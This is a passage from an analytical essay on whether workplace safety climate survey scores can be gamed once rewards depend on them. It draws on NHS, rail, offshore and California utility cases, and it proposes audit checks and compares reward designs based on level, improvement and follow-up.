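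The ranking of trusts changed little between 2021 and 2022. Eight of the top ten stayed in the top ten, and seven of the bottom ten stayed in the bottom ten. In the lowest-scoring trusts, as many as half the staff did not feel safe to speak up, compared with about a fifth in the highest-scoring. Part of the ranking's stability reflects the kind of work trusts do, since community trusts usually score well and ambulance trusts badly. But scores would have changed much more if they were mostly luck, and if trusts could easily manage their scores, more of the bottom ten would presumably have climbed out.

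### Why the NHS may have escaped

The NHS survey is unusually hard to manipulate. A national centre administers it, trusts must take part, and every eligible employee receives an invitation. The average trust also has about 3,600 replies, so raising its score by five points would require about 180 people to change their answers, and a chief executive who pressed that many employees would struggle to keep it secret. On a ward with 20 replies, one changed response would be enough.

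The consequences were also fairly remote for most managers. Publication embarrasses a trust's board, but a ward manager loses nothing personally if her hospital drops a few places in a table. The NHS figures are therefore good evidence that publication alone does not produce a general rise in scores, but poor evidence about what happens when a manager's pay depends on the answers of 16 people she works with every day.

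Falling national figures also do not rule out gaming by some trusts. If one trust in ten had inflated its score by five points, the national average would have risen by only half a point, and a real decline elsewhere would easily have hidden that rise.

The better answers about immediate managers are harder to interpret. Managers may well have improved, since fewer staff also reported bullying by managers (9.1% in 2025, compared with 11.5% in 2021). But immediate managers are also best placed to influence what staff write, and a nurse who wanted to be kind to her boss while complaining about the trust would give the same pattern of answers. The survey cannot separate the two explanations, though it does show that staff were not giving the same answer to every question.

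A board that wanted good news could cite the NHS "health and safety climate" score from the same results. That score rose from 5.28 out of 10 in 2021 to 5.48 in 2025, while the score for raising concerns fell from 6.54 to 6.37. Despite its name, the climate score mainly covers workload, staffing, equipment and wellbeing, along with whether people report violence and harassment. It does not cover whether staff feel able to report a danger to patients.

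Incentives have since become stronger. Under the *NHS Oversight Framework*, published in June 2025, NHS England uses a range of measures to rank trusts in public league tables. Trusts that persistently perform poorly face intervention, and the best may gain more autonomy. Survey results can visibly affect a trust's standing. In its summary for the last quarter of 2025/26, NHS England attributes a marked improvement at the North East Ambulance Service to its staff survey measures.

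The 2025 survey ran from September to November, after the framework came out, and its results were mostly worse than the previous year's. NHS Providers' *NHS Staff Survey results 2025* (2026), an analysis by the trusts' membership body, reports that the share of staff who would recommend their organisation as a place to work fell from 60.8% to 58.1%. The new league tables had not led to widespread flattering answers by then, although trusts had had only a few months to respond.

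Patient Safety Learning reports that an updated framework now includes an "advocacy rate", which combines two survey results and covers whether staff would recommend their trust. This offers a better test for gaming than anything the NHS has produced so far. If scores on the questions in the advocacy rate rise while scores on neighbouring questions that do not count towards the league table stay flat, gaming would be a possible explanation. A rise across all the questions would be more consistent with real improvement.

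### What nobody has tested

The most obvious missing study is a trial that pays managers for climate scores in some units but not in others. It may be missing partly because it would need so many units. At Johns Hopkins, the changes in units' scores over two years had a standard deviation of about 16.7 points. With similar variation, a trial would need about 175 units in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference between them (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 16.7² ÷ 5²), and Johns Hopkins had 144 units in total. A trial that assigned whole hospitals to each group, to keep ward managers in different groups from sharing information, would need even more units.

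A bonus might raise scores by making work safer, so even a clear difference in scores would not show gaming. The researchers would also need a measure of safety that the bonus did not distort.

No study has measured how the effect on climate scores grows with the stakes, for example by comparing a mention in an annual appraisal, a 2% bonus and the threat of dismissal. An employer who wants to know how small a bonus has to be to avoid distorting the answers has only theory to go on. Studies also haven't compared paying the manager alone with paying the whole team, although the two give staff quite different reasons to give generous scores.

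It is also unknown whether a climate score still predicts harm after it becomes a target, which is the concern behind Goodhart's law. This would be very difficult to test. Suppose a bonus weakened a correlation like the one Payne and colleagues found, from −0.35 to −0.2. A study would need almost 600 sites with the bonus and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A firm with 62 sites, like the one they studied, could lose much of the score's predictive value without detecting the loss in its own data.

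No study has followed what happens after an employer withdraws a reward. Staff might go back to answering candidly, or they might remember for years that their answers once affected somebody's pay. A large employer already planning to introduce a bonus could learn something about how rewards affect answers, at little cost, by starting the bonus at different sites in a random order and using the same survey throughout.

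## How to tell an earned rise from a managed one

A board member who receives a higher climate score can test it without waiting for the missing experiments. She needs both years' results by unit and job, some records from outside the survey, and a few dozen interviews. A Norwegian case shows why these checks are useful. Rolfsen (2012), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, describes how DNV, a risk management company, surveyed staff at the Norwegian National Rail Administration in 2010 and 2011. Scores rose significantly on nearly every theme. DNV also held more than 200 interviews over the two rounds. In 2011, apart from some managers, most interviewees struggled to name any change in daily work that could explain the higher scores.

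Rolfsen, who worked for DNV, concluded that staff had noticed management paying more attention to safety but the culture had not changed. DNV had expected this because it thought the time between the surveys was too short for the culture to change, and that expectation may have influenced how its interviewers interpreted what they heard. They did hear of some progress. After a controller nearly cleared two trains towards each other on a single track, the organisation looked at the design of the control room and its own scattered procedures instead of simply blaming him. The rise was probably mostly managed and partly earned.

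The table lists seven checks, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | Earned rise | Managed rise | Innocent explanation that could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate both scores on the same statements, jobs and units | Most of the rise remains | Much of it disappears | The discarded statements covered the work that improved |
| Compare response rates by unit | Steady or higher | Lower where staff were unhappiest | Staff missed the invitation or distrusted the link |
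| Compare the spread of answers | Largest gains where the work changed | Similar gains on every statement, and more people giving one answer throughout | One visible improvement made staff more generous about everything, or they were tired |
| Compare managers with front-line staff | Front-line answers move towards managers' | Managers' answers rise and front-line answers do not | Managers hear about improvements before crews see them |
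| Examine records that are costly to fake | Repairs get done and concerns get answers | No matching change | A planned shutdown cleared the backlog |
| Interview people chosen by outsiders | Staff at several levels describe the same specific changes | Only managers can give examples | Staff are wary of strangers, or too new to compare |
| Repeat the survey under outside administration | A similar score | A lower score | Staff would have been franker with outsiders in the earlier year too |

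### Recalculating the score

The auditor should start with the individual answers from both years and keep only the statements whose wording did not change, the units that existed in both years, and the jobs surveyed in both years. If the employer has promised not to release individual answers, whoever holds them can do the calculation following the auditor's instructions. A rise that comes from a new questionnaire or a different mix of respondents will shrink in this comparison, before anyone has to accuse a manager.

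An auditor can calculate the rise separately for statements that contain the word "safety" and statements that don't. In the questionnaire that DNV gave to Norwegian rail managers, statements with the word drew significantly higher scores. Managers told the consultants that the word set off "organisational reflexes" and that they thought harder about the other statements. If staff have become more positive about "safety" but not about staffing, tools or the time they have for a job, they may have learned what the employer wants to hear.

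The auditor needs to check response rates unit by unit, because a steady overall rate can hide a sharp fall in one crew's rate. The auditor can also work out how unhappy the missing people would have to be to cancel the rise. Suppose 60 of 100 staff were positive last year and 56 of 80 are positive this year, so the score rises from 60% to 70%. The score would have stayed at 60% if 100 people had replied again and only four of the missing 20 had been positive. That would be a very unhappy group, so non-response is a possible explanation for the rise but not an obvious one.

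People also fail to reply for reasons unrelated to safety climate. When DNV surveyed its own staff about cybersecurity, only 30% of the 113 people it invited in one country replied, compared with 67% in another. Bach, Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *When Technology Isn't Enough*, think the likely reason was a local policy against links in emails. Some staff mistook the invitation for a phishing attempt.

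### Patterns in the answers

Real improvements are usually uneven across survey themes. If a plant has repaired its machinery but done nothing about staffing, scores for equipment should rise more than scores for workload. The Norwegian rail administration had put much of its effort into learning from incidents, so DNV expected the largest gains there. Instead, scores rose by similar amounts on every theme, which was one of Rolfsen's main reasons for doubting that the work had changed. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since staff who see one thing improve may feel better about management and give higher scores on everything.

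The auditor should also count how many people gave the same answer to every statement. *Identifying and addressing the limitations of safety climate surveys* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) examined 110,014 questionnaires that US naval aircrew completed between 2000 and 2009. In 8% of them, the respondent gave the same rating to all 52 statements in the analysis, and in another quarter the respondent used only two of the five ratings. The average respondent gave their most common rating to about 36 statements in 2000 and to more than 40 by 2009. Uniform answering was more common after the Navy made the survey compulsory in late 2004.

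Completion time is a useful clue if the survey software records it. Among aircrew who took ten minutes or less, 49% gave one rating to at least 45 statements, compared with 28% of those who took longer. O'Connor and colleagues blame low motivation, long questionnaires and too many surveys, not pressure from commanders. Uniform answers were not always favourable to the squadron, since over the years more people answered mostly "strongly agree" but more also answered mostly "neutral" or below. Uniform answering therefore makes a score less informative than it seems, and the auditor needs other evidence to learn whether anyone pushed the score upwards.

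Negatively worded statements help identify people who agree with everything. Someone who marks "agree" from top to bottom also agrees that leaders cut corners. Scores on both positive and negative statements should improve in an earned rise, but if the answers are careless or coached, scores on the positive statements may improve while those on the negative ones stay flat or get worse. However, the aircrew seem to have found the negative statements confusing. About 16% of their answers to these were unfavourable, compared with 4.5% across all statements, and O'Connor and colleagues doubt that all of the unfavourable answers reflected real dissatisfaction.

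The auditor should next compare managers with the people they manage, calculating a separate score for each level of the hierarchy in both years. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance*, written for pipeline companies, recommends looking for differences between levels. Suppose the managers' score rises from 80% to 90% while the front-line score stays at 55%. The overall rise then comes from managers, whose own performance the score reflects, while the staff closest to the danger report no improvement. If the front-line score rises from 55% to 65% and the managers' score stays at 80%, an earned rise is more plausible, although pressure on front-line staff would produce the same figures. The gap can also narrow because managers have become more critical of their own work, which may be the most encouraging result in the survey even though it lowers the overall score.

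### Records that are costly to fake

The auditor should look for records that can be checked against the work itself, such as repair sign-offs. A manager can influence a survey answer with a remark at a staff meeting, but to make an unfinished repair look finished, somebody has to sign for work that a visitor can inspect.

An auditor can start with overdue repairs to safety equipment. She takes the list of repairs the site recorded as complete, picks 20 at random and inspects them in person. She should also check whether managers moved the due dates, because a backlog can disappear if every deadline shifts by six months. A rising backlog does not prove that a better score is false, since staff who trust management more may report faults they used to ignore.

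The auditor learns more from reported concerns when she finds out what happened to them. She can take 20 concerns from each year and check how many received an answer, how long it took and whether anything changed. Where staff gave their names, she can ask them. A count of reports is much weaker evidence. Incident reports at the Norwegian rail administration increased dramatically between the two surveys, but interviewees described the same reluctance to report as before. Rolfsen attributes the increase mainly to the administration combining information from different sources in its main incident database.

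Stopped jobs, where a worker halts a task because it seems dangerous, are harder to interpret. A rise can mean that workers feel freer to stop or that the work has become more hazardous, and a fall can mean that the work is safer or that workers are afraid to stop. The auditor has to read individual cases to find out what the hazard was, whether anyone removed it and what happened to the person who spoke up. If a worker lost overtime soon after stopping a job, a later drop in stopped jobs may reflect fear of the same treatment.

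Whoever runs the audit should choose which records to use before looking at them. With ten unrelated records, each as likely to improve as to get worse, there is about a 95% chance that at least three will improve by luck. A site manager who chooses afterwards can present only the ones that improved.

### Interviews and a second survey

Interviewers should ask for examples instead of opinions. "What do you do differently from a year ago?" is harder to answer falsely than "Is safety better?", because a true answer should match what colleagues describe. Outsiders should draw the interviewees' names from the full staff list, including night shifts and contractors, preferably on the day of the interviews. Interviewees can still be coached, as the Union Pacific case showed.

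Interviewing more employees makes an auditor more likely to find out about coaching. Suppose one employee in ten was told how to answer the survey, and half of those would admit it to an interviewer. Thirty randomly chosen interviews then have about a 79% chance of producing at least one such account (1 − 0.95³⁰), compared with about 40% for ten interviews. A single account can come from someone with a grudge, so the auditor should check it with others on the same crew.

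According to the Canada Energy Regulator, outside interviewers tend to get franker answers where trust is low, but staff in a close-knit organisation may not open up to a stranger, and outsiders may misunderstand the work, so it suggests a mixed team. It also recommends using at least three of five methods (surveys, document reviews, observation of work, interviews and focus groups), because a questionnaire alone is not effective. Rolfsen concluded the same about questionnaires, although DNV sells the interviews as well.

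If doubts remain, an outside organisation can repeat the survey with the same statements, send out the invitations itself and keep the answers away from managers. A much lower score is a warning but not proof of a managed rise, because staff may have inflated their answers equally in both of the employer's surveys. To measure how much the administrator affects the score, the employer can send its own link to a random half of staff while the outside organisation sends its link to the other half. With 80 replies in each half, only a difference of about 15 points would stand out from chance, but with 1,000 in each, four or five points would be enough. The result applies only to that year, so an employer that doubts its own surveys does better to hand them over permanently and start a new series.

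### When honest answers mislead

These checks mostly look for careless, selective or insincere answers. But a questionnaire can miss the culture even when everyone answers honestly, as the Dutch safety researcher Frank Guldenmund argued in 2007. He called the climate questionnaire quick but "dirty", as O'Connor and colleagues recount, and said such questionnaires had not been very successful at exposing the core of a safety culture. Most employees see little of senior management's work, so their answers about it largely reflect how far they trust management in general, and that trust may be sincere but mistaken.

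Norwegian rail staff rated their organisation highly for reporting incidents. Interviews showed that they readily reported technical faults but kept quiet about their own and their colleagues' mistakes, because they feared punishment and thought it disloyal to report a colleague. An employee who reports every broken signal can honestly agree that staff report problems. Checks on coaching or response rates would not have found this omission.

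The best-known test of the objection concerns Snorre Alpha (also called Snorre A), a Norwegian oil and gas platform. On 28 November 2004, gas from a damaged well rose through the sea beneath the platform, which had 216 people on board. Lindberg writes in *Blowout on Snorre A* that the crew regained control the next morning and that nobody died. The safety regulator found 28 breaches of its rules and serious failures to follow company requirements, assess risks and involve management. Statoil, the operator, later added in *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) that the organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions.

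Researchers had surveyed safety culture on the platform in 2003. In *Assessing safety culture*, first published in 2009, Antonsen compared the results with two investigations of the blowout. According to *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), he found that the survey and the investigations gave opposite pictures, and he preferred the investigations because they were more thorough.

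That is a serious failure for a survey meant to warn of danger, but one platform is not enough to establish how often it happens. Investigators look for faults after a blowout, and would probably find some on platforms where nothing has gone wrong. The survey also came at least eleven months before the blowout, while Statoil was still absorbing an organisation it had taken over in January 2003. Of the 28 breaches, 21 occurred on land, during planning, so a crew could have described life on the platform accurately and known little about the planners' mistakes.

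Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues repeated the comparison with a much shorter gap. In 2013 they surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron, and 31 of its 76 members replied. A few weeks later, one of its helicopters hit a light post with its rotor while taxiing. The respondents had mostly described a mature culture, in which crews balanced safety against the mission and were trusted to break rules for safety reasons. However, 32% chose a description in which crews also broke rules for operational advantage. The accident investigation described deviations from standard radio calls and a crew that said nothing about the post. The squadron had hardly changed in between, so the two methods gave different results for much the same culture.

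The title's claim that such assessments "inversely predict" safety goes too far. Showing that would require many squadrons, including low-scoring ones and ones without accidents, but the researchers studied one squadron and one accident. They also assigned the maturity levels to the investigators' findings themselves. On one theme, how free crews felt to make their own safety decisions, the investigation pointed to a more mature culture than the survey did. Steijn (2024) concludes that researchers still have no definitive answer on whether safety culture and safety performance are related.

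In *Seeking a scientific and pragmatic approach to safety culture*, Sherratt, Szabo and Hallowell more radically propose dropping "safety culture" from safety research and studying its components separately, with safety climate as one possible component. For a board, this would mean testing the quality of repairs or risk assessments directly.

A questionnaire may still locate weak units, even if it overrates all units by about the same amount, and the Canada Energy Regulator recommends surveys for this preliminary work. This works as long as people in weak units can see their problems and dare to mention them. A crew that has grown used to a hazard will not report it, and a frightened crew may score higher than a confident one. In DNV's cybersecurity pilot, the two countries had similar overall survey profiles, although staff in one had generally done worse at spotting simulated phishing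 emails. This proves little because the weaker country returned only about 34 replies, but it is a reason to visit a few high-scoring units as well.

### A worked case

Suppose a chemical plant's manager tells the board that the climate score has risen from 58% to 70% in a year. Last year 93 of 160 respondents were positive, and this year 105 of 150 were. The board asks an outside auditor to check.

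She finds that the plant replaced one of its ten statements, "It is difficult to raise problems here", with "Managers here value safety". On the other nine statements, 100 of last year's 160 respondents were positive (62.5%), and this year's count stays at 105 of 150. The plant also invited ten head-office managers for the first time, and all ten were positive. Without them, this year's score is 95 out of 140, or 68%. These two corrections reduce the rise from 12 points to about five, and neither requires her to judge anyone's motives.

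The table shows the recalculated results and those of a survey that an outside firm ran three months later using the same nine statements.

| Group | Invited | Positive last year | Positive this year | Positive in outside survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | 60 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 30 of 48 (63%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |
| Night shift | 50 | 20 of 40 (50%) | 15 of 22 (68%) | 21 of 36 (58%) |
| Maintenance | 35 | 18 of 30 (60%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 20 of 28 (71%) |
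| Warehouse | 25 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 13 of 21 (62%) |
| Supervisors | 22 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 17 of 20 (85%) | 17 of 21 (81%) |

Front-line staff as a whole rose from 60% to 65% and supervisors from 80% to 85%, so the gap between them stayed at 20 points. This comparison doesn't support either explanation over the other, so the auditor looks at the separate groups.

The gain in maintenance is probably earned. Only three more people were positive, which could easily be luck, but overdue safety repairs fell from 48 to 21 in a year without a planned shutdown, and nobody had moved the deadlines. The auditor inspected 20 repairs that the plant had recorded as complete, and 19 were. Five of the six maintenance workers she interviewed said without prompting that a new planner now schedules safety repairs ahead of production work.

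The warehouse's score fell while the plant's total rose. Four fewer people there responded positively, which could again be chance, but the outside survey gave much the same result. Five of the six warehouse staff the auditor interviewed complained about agency drivers who did not know the forklift routes. The survey did locate a weak unit, although it was not visible in the plant manager's single figure.

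The night shift has the largest rise and the least clear evidence. Only 22 people replied, compared with 40 last year. If 40 had replied again and five of the missing 18 had been positive, the score would still be 50%. Ten of the 22 gave the same answer to all nine statements, compared with three of 40 the year before. The auditor learns that the supervisor passed round a tablet at the end of a twelve-hour shift. Either tiredness or a supervisor standing nearby could explain both the missing replies and the identical answers. Because both oddities may have the same cause, she should not count them as separate signs of pressure.

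The other evidence about the night shift is mixed. Staff received answers to nine of the 12 concerns they raised this year, compared with five of 14 last year, which suggests a real improvement. Three of the six people she interviewed had noticed the quicker answers. Two others said the supervisor had asked them not to let the shift down in the survey, and the sixth had joined a month before. The outside survey's score of 58% is eight points above last year's, with a margin of error of about 22 points either way, so it is consistent with either no improvement or the full 18-point rise.

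The auditor should tell the board that the night shift's result is unresolved. Another survey of at most 50 people is unlikely to settle it. The shift's record of stopped jobs may be more useful, because the number fell from nine to three. If most of last year's nine involved a machine that kept jamming, and maintenance has since repaired it, the fall is good news. If the machine still jams and the crew now clears it while it is running, the night shift has become more dangerous as its score has risen.

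## Choosing what to reward: the level, the change, the follow-up or nothing

The chemical plant's board must now decide what its manager's bonus should depend on. If the bonus requires a score of at least 65%, he earns it on both his own figure of 70% and the auditor's corrected 68%. If it requires a gain of ten points, he earns it on his own figures but not on the auditor's, which show a rise of about five. If it depends on dealing with what staff report, the completed repairs count in his favour, and the warehouse's complaint about agency drivers counts against him until he acts on it. If it depends on none of these, he has less to gain from replacing an awkward survey statement.

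Regulators, clients and rating bodies have the same four options.

| What earns the reward | Best argument | Gaming it invites | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high score or level | People face the danger as it is now, whatever the trend | Any method of raising a score, or rehearsing for an audit | Large organisations that outsiders assess in several ways |
| Improvement | Weak units have a reason to try | Starting from a low baseline, or saving improvements for later | Large units with several years of earlier results |
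| Follow-up | Staff can report bad news without costing their manager the reward | Pressing staff to reply, choosing easy actions, closing actions on paper | Most outside schemes, if somebody inspects the work |
| Nothing | Staff have the fewest reasons to flatter | Little, but managers can ignore the results | Small wards and crews, and new surveys |

### Rewarding a high score

A client hiring a contractor to work beside a live railway line cares how the contractor handles danger now, so the level matters more than the change. A firm that has improved from very poor to poor is still a bad choice, and a firm that has been careful for twenty years should not lose the contract because it has little room to improve. But rewarding the level only makes sense if the client can measure it well, and firms can raise their scores without changing how they work.

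A single pass mark also gives the strongest incentive to units already close to it. Suppose 20 people on a ward answer the survey, and the head nurse receives £1,000 if the ward scores at least 60%. Raising the ward's true score by five percentage points adds about £180 to her expected bonus if the ward starts at 55%. It adds only about £15 if the ward starts at 30%, where patients probably need the improvement most, and less than £10 if it starts at 80%.

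The Dutch Safety Culture Ladder rewards a level without relying on a survey score. ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, developed it, and NEN, the Dutch standards institute, now runs it. Auditors interview staff, watch them work and place the company on one of five steps. Some construction and rail clients require a particular step in their tenders, so a company's step can decide whether it gets the work. A few flattering questionnaire answers will not move a company up a step, and auditors can ask workers to explain their answers.

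On the other hand, a contract is worth more than most managers' bonuses, and the employees the auditor interviews work for the company that wants it. The company can prepare them for the questions or steer the auditor towards its best sites. Its step on the ladder may also be wrong even when everyone is candid, as the Dutch helicopter squadron's view of its own maturity may have been. To find out whether contractors on higher steps are safer, clients would need to compare serious accidents among companies on different steps that do similarly dangerous work. They would also need to allow for company size, because large firms can more easily afford certification and may have had fewer accidents anyway.

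Sherratt and colleagues object to any rule that requires a demonstrably good safety culture. They argue that assessors are wrong to add up scores for training, procedures and management commitment and call the total "safety culture". Each score may be informative, but nobody has shown that the total measures the culture as a whole. The researchers also asked 516 volunteers, mostly safety professionals and construction managers, "What is safety culture?" Some described visible practices such as following procedures, others described shared beliefs, and 6% said they deliberately avoid the term. These percentages may not hold for the whole industry, but a regulator who demands a good safety culture cannot assume that all firms will understand the term in the same way.

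Construction adds a practical difficulty, because sites change daily and trades come and go. A certificate describes a company, but the workers on its next site may include subcontractors who arrived that week. Sherratt and colleagues prefer to examine conditions that a firm can change. To assess supervisors, for example, they suggest looking at how many workers each one supervises, how many hours they work and how well trained they are, and comparing the findings with workers' answers to a climate survey. A client's contract could cap the number of workers per supervisor. A firm might respond by giving the title of supervisor to someone who spends the day on other work, but a site inspector could detect that more easily than a false survey answer.

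Their objection is weaker against climate scores used only to measure climate. They accept that these scores measure workers' opinions and that the opinions correlate with safety performance, but they reject inferring from those opinions the kind of verdict on the whole culture that a ladder gives.

### Rewarding improvement

A reward for improvement gives the head nurse of a ward that scores 30% as much reason to try as the head nurse of one that scores 55%. It also makes some allowance for the kind of work, since an ambulance service may never match a community clinic's score but can still raise its own.

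When improvement is rewarded, gaming starts with the baseline. Suppose a ward's true share of positive replies is 55% every year, and 20 people reply to each survey. If nine replies are positive this year, the ward scores 45% and has a 59% chance of gaining at least ten points next year without any real change. If 13 are positive, it scores 65% and the chance falls to 6%. A head nurse who knows that this year's survey will set her baseline therefore has an incentive to hold it in a bad month. A newly appointed head nurse gains the most, because people will blame her predecessor for the low score.

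Later she has a reason to spread out her improvements. Suppose she could replace faulty monitors and fix the night rota this year, and each would raise the score by ten points. Doing both now would earn her one bonus, but leaving the rota until next year would earn her two. The score would be accurate in both years, so checks on survey answers would not reveal a problem, but patients would spend an extra year on an understaffed ward.

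An employer can reduce both temptations by comparing the average of several surveys from before it announced the reward with the average of several later ones. That takes years, and many ward managers will have moved on by then, so the method suits a whole hospital or a large plant better than a single ward. One drawback of rewarding improvement is that strong units have little room to rise. The Johns Hopkins rule avoided this by letting them qualify on the level of their score instead.

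### Rewarding follow-up

The usual argument for a bonus, and a serious one, is that managers ignore a score that has no consequences. A head nurse who is short of staff will attend to whatever her superiors ask about, and can easily leave a survey report in a drawer. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates the state's private utilities, accepts part of this argument. Its *Decision Adopting a Safety Culture Assessment Framework for the Large Investor-Owned Utilities* (2025) says that pointing out weaknesses every four years "is not sufficient to embed continued improvement" and that leaders have to act on them.

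The consequences for a manager can instead depend on what she does about the score. Suppose one ward scores 48%, and its head nurse deals with nine of the ten problems her staff raised. Another ward scores 72%, and its head nurse never opens the report. A bonus for the level of the score would go to the second head nurse. A bonus for follow-up would go to the first, and her staff could be just as critical next year without costing her the bonus.

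This works only if every ward has the same duties. If only wards below 60% must write an action plan and report on it monthly, a low score brings extra work, and head nurses have a reason to avoid one even though no money depends on the score.

The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that rates hospitals, rewards follow-up. Its *Staff Work Together to Prevent Errors* lists what a hospital should do over a 24-month period. The hospital should survey staff about safety culture, compare the results with a benchmark, discuss them with staff, and hold senior leaders accountable for the response rate and for using the results. It should also train staff, provide for future surveys and choose improvements to make. The list contains no minimum score, so a hospital whose staff are very critical can still earn credit by doing these things. Patients can therefore learn from the rating whether a hospital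 has a process for listening to its staff, but not what the staff said.

Leapfrog Group's companion measure, *Effective Leadership to Prevent Errors*, could undo some of this. It gives credit to hospitals that make "system performance" part of performance reviews and pay. A hospital could satisfy it by using infection rates or completed improvements. But an executive who wants a figure that already exists for every ward might choose the climate score, and then pay managers for a number that Leapfrog's other measure leaves out.

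### California's certificate

California attaches a much larger reward to follow-up. In 2018 an old Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) power line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, according to a *Los Angeles Times* article republished by Consumer Watchdog. The next year, while PG&E was in bankruptcy, the state passed a law creating a fund to reimburse its three largest private electricity companies for damage claims from wildfires their equipment starts. The law also introduced an annual safety certificate to encourage the companies to invest in safety.

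One condition for the certificate concerns safety culture. The state's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety (Energy Safety) surveys each utility's workforce about general safety culture, personal safety and wildfire safety. According to CPUC's *Resolution SPD-26* (2024), Energy Safety may follow up with interviews or focus groups. Managers also assess their own organisation. In the 2023 round, Energy Safety required utilities to submit safety culture objectives and report their progress on its earlier recommendations. Energy Safety then publishes a report with new recommendations. A utility is in "good standing" once it agrees to implement them, even if its staff were very critical.

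Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* lists six other conditions, including an approved wildfire plan, evidence that the utility is carrying it out, a board safety committee and an approved executive pay structure.

Energy Safety's *SB 254 Resiliency Study Submission to the California Earthquake Authority* (2026) explains that after a fire, a utility normally has to prove it acted reasonably to avoid repaying the fund. If it held a certificate when the fire started, the CPUC presumes it acted reasonably unless someone shows otherwise. Even if the CPUC finds that it acted unreasonably, the certificate may limit how much it must repay. After a fire that destroys a town, that protection could be worth far more than any manager's bonus.

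Energy Safety has little discretion to refuse a certificate. Its director "shall issue" one to a utility that documents the required steps, under the statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 8389*. The certificate lasts 12 months, and the law provides no process for revoking it. Energy Safety warns that a certificate does not mean a utility has done everything possible to prevent fires.

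Until 2025 the law required an assessment every year. Counsel Stack's *California § 8386.2* shows that an amendment changed this to at least once every two years, effective September 2025. The CPUC must separately have an independent evaluator assess each utility's whole safety culture at least every five years. Dropping the yearly requirement probably makes sense, because Energy Safety issued its "2024" reports on PG&E and Southern California Edison only in late December 2025, which would have left the companies little time to act before another yearly assessment. But because certificates still last a year, a utility can now obtain two in a row by agreeing to one set of recommendations.

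PG&E received its report on 19 December 2025 and accepted all the recommendations on 5 January. Refusing would have put its certificate at risk, so its acceptance is weak evidence of its commitment. The law therefore also requires quarterly progress reports, and Energy Safety must investigate if it has reason to doubt them.

An opinion article in Pasadena Now calls the certificates rubber-stamped. Energy Safety issued one to Edison less than a month before the Eaton Fire of January 2025. The article cites company records, reviewed by the *Los Angeles Times*, showing 94 open work orders on towers near where the fire started. Nearly three dozen carried a risk of ignition. The article blames the CPUC, although Energy Safety issues the certificates. The open work orders show that a utility can complete the steps for a certificate while potentially dangerous repairs are waiting, but they do not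 establish what caused the fire.

Energy Safety wants to keep the incentive, and notes that it judges whether a utility is carrying out its wildfire plan by the actions taken, not their outcome. This is defensible, since whether a spark becomes a catastrophe depends partly on the wind, but somebody then has to check whether the actions were the right ones.

A California utility without a safety certificate loses financial protection but can still supply electricity, and it can qualify for the certificate without showing that its culture is good. Sherratt and colleagues, whose research began with the California assessments, make the requirement sound stricter than it is when they describe the assessments as underpinning "licenses to operate". They are more persuasive when they warn that official assessments create false confidence. A resident who hears that the state has given her utility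 a safety certificate could easily think it means more than Energy Safety intends.

### How follow-up becomes paperwork

A company that has to demonstrate follow-up will tend to report what it can count. *Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Quarterly Notification* (2026) reports that the company's leaders spent 239,923 hours in the field with workers between April and June, equivalent to about 460 people working full time. The company lists these hours under two of its four recommendations. The hours are valuable if leaders hear about hazards and deal with them, but an hour a manager spends answering emails in his truck could add just as much to the total.

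Another recommendation is that PG&E watch for time pressure and overload. In response, the company lists a safety talk for 679 new employees, daily weather monitoring to plan work in advance, an excavation exercise, and recognition for workers who speak up. Planning around the weather could well reduce pressure on crews, but PG&E gives no figure for overtime or workload, so readers cannot tell whether the pressure fell. None of this suggests that PG&E gamed its report, since the law requires it to describe what it has done.

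Labels such as "completed" and "delayed" also depend on definitions. By the end of June, PG&E had put about 70 miles of power line underground toward its target of 360 for the year, about nine miles behind its own schedule. Its summary table shows no delayed commitments because this target is annual and has no quarterly milestones. The company explains this directly below the table, but a board member who saw only the table would miss it.

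Follow-up can also make the climate score a target again. Energy Safety recommended that Edison set measurable safety culture objectives, and *Southern California Edison Company's Quarterly Notification* (2026) reports progress partly through staff surveys. Among employees who work on the distribution network, the share who said time pressure did not compromise safety rose from 63% in 2023 to 80% in 2025, and the share willing to raise concerns with a supervisor rose from 67% to 78%. Edison presents these surveys as "independent validation" of its progress, though they are its own. The gains may be real, but managers now know that a regulator will read next year's results.

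A regulator can reject weak follow-up. Southern California Gas submitted an improvement plan in July 2022, after consultants had assessed its safety culture. In December 2023 the CPUC told it, with a few exceptions, to "go back to the drawing board", as the company acknowledges in its *Revised Safety Culture Improvement Plan* (2024). The CPUC applied a stricter test than whether the company had agreed to the recommendations, but the process was slow, and the revised plan is dated more than two years after the first.

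Closing actions on paper is simpler inside a firm. A manager with 20 actions can replace some signs, update some documents, leave the faulty gas detector for last and report that 95% are complete. An employer can make this harder by ranking actions by the danger they address and by letting the person who raised a concern confirm that somebody has dealt with it. It can also inspect a random sample, as the chemical plant's auditor did with 20 repairs. If one in ten "closed" actions is unfinished, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one unfinished action.

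Rewarding a high response rate creates a different problem, because staff who are pressed to reply may answer carelessly and make the score less informative. Suppose 24 of a ward's 40 staff reply willingly and 12 of them are positive, so the ward scores 50%. The hospital wants 80% of staff to reply, so the head nurse persuades eight more. They resent the interruption and tick "agree" for every item to finish quickly, so they all count as positive. The score rises to 20 out of 32, or 63%, although she never asked anyone for a favourable answer. If they had ticked "disagree" for every item, it would have fallen to 38%.

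It is safer to reward a hospital for making the survey easy to answer. At Southern California Edison (SCE), an electric utility, participation in the most recent comprehensive assessment, in 2023, averaged 48%. SCE says it has since stopped scheduling its own surveys at the same time as the regulator's, made the survey easier to answer on a phone, and told staff more about how it uses the answers. Its distribution staff reached 55% in a shorter survey in early 2026. An employer can also give people paid time to answer and have an outsider send the reminders, so that supervisors don't have to.

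### Keeping the results for diagnosis

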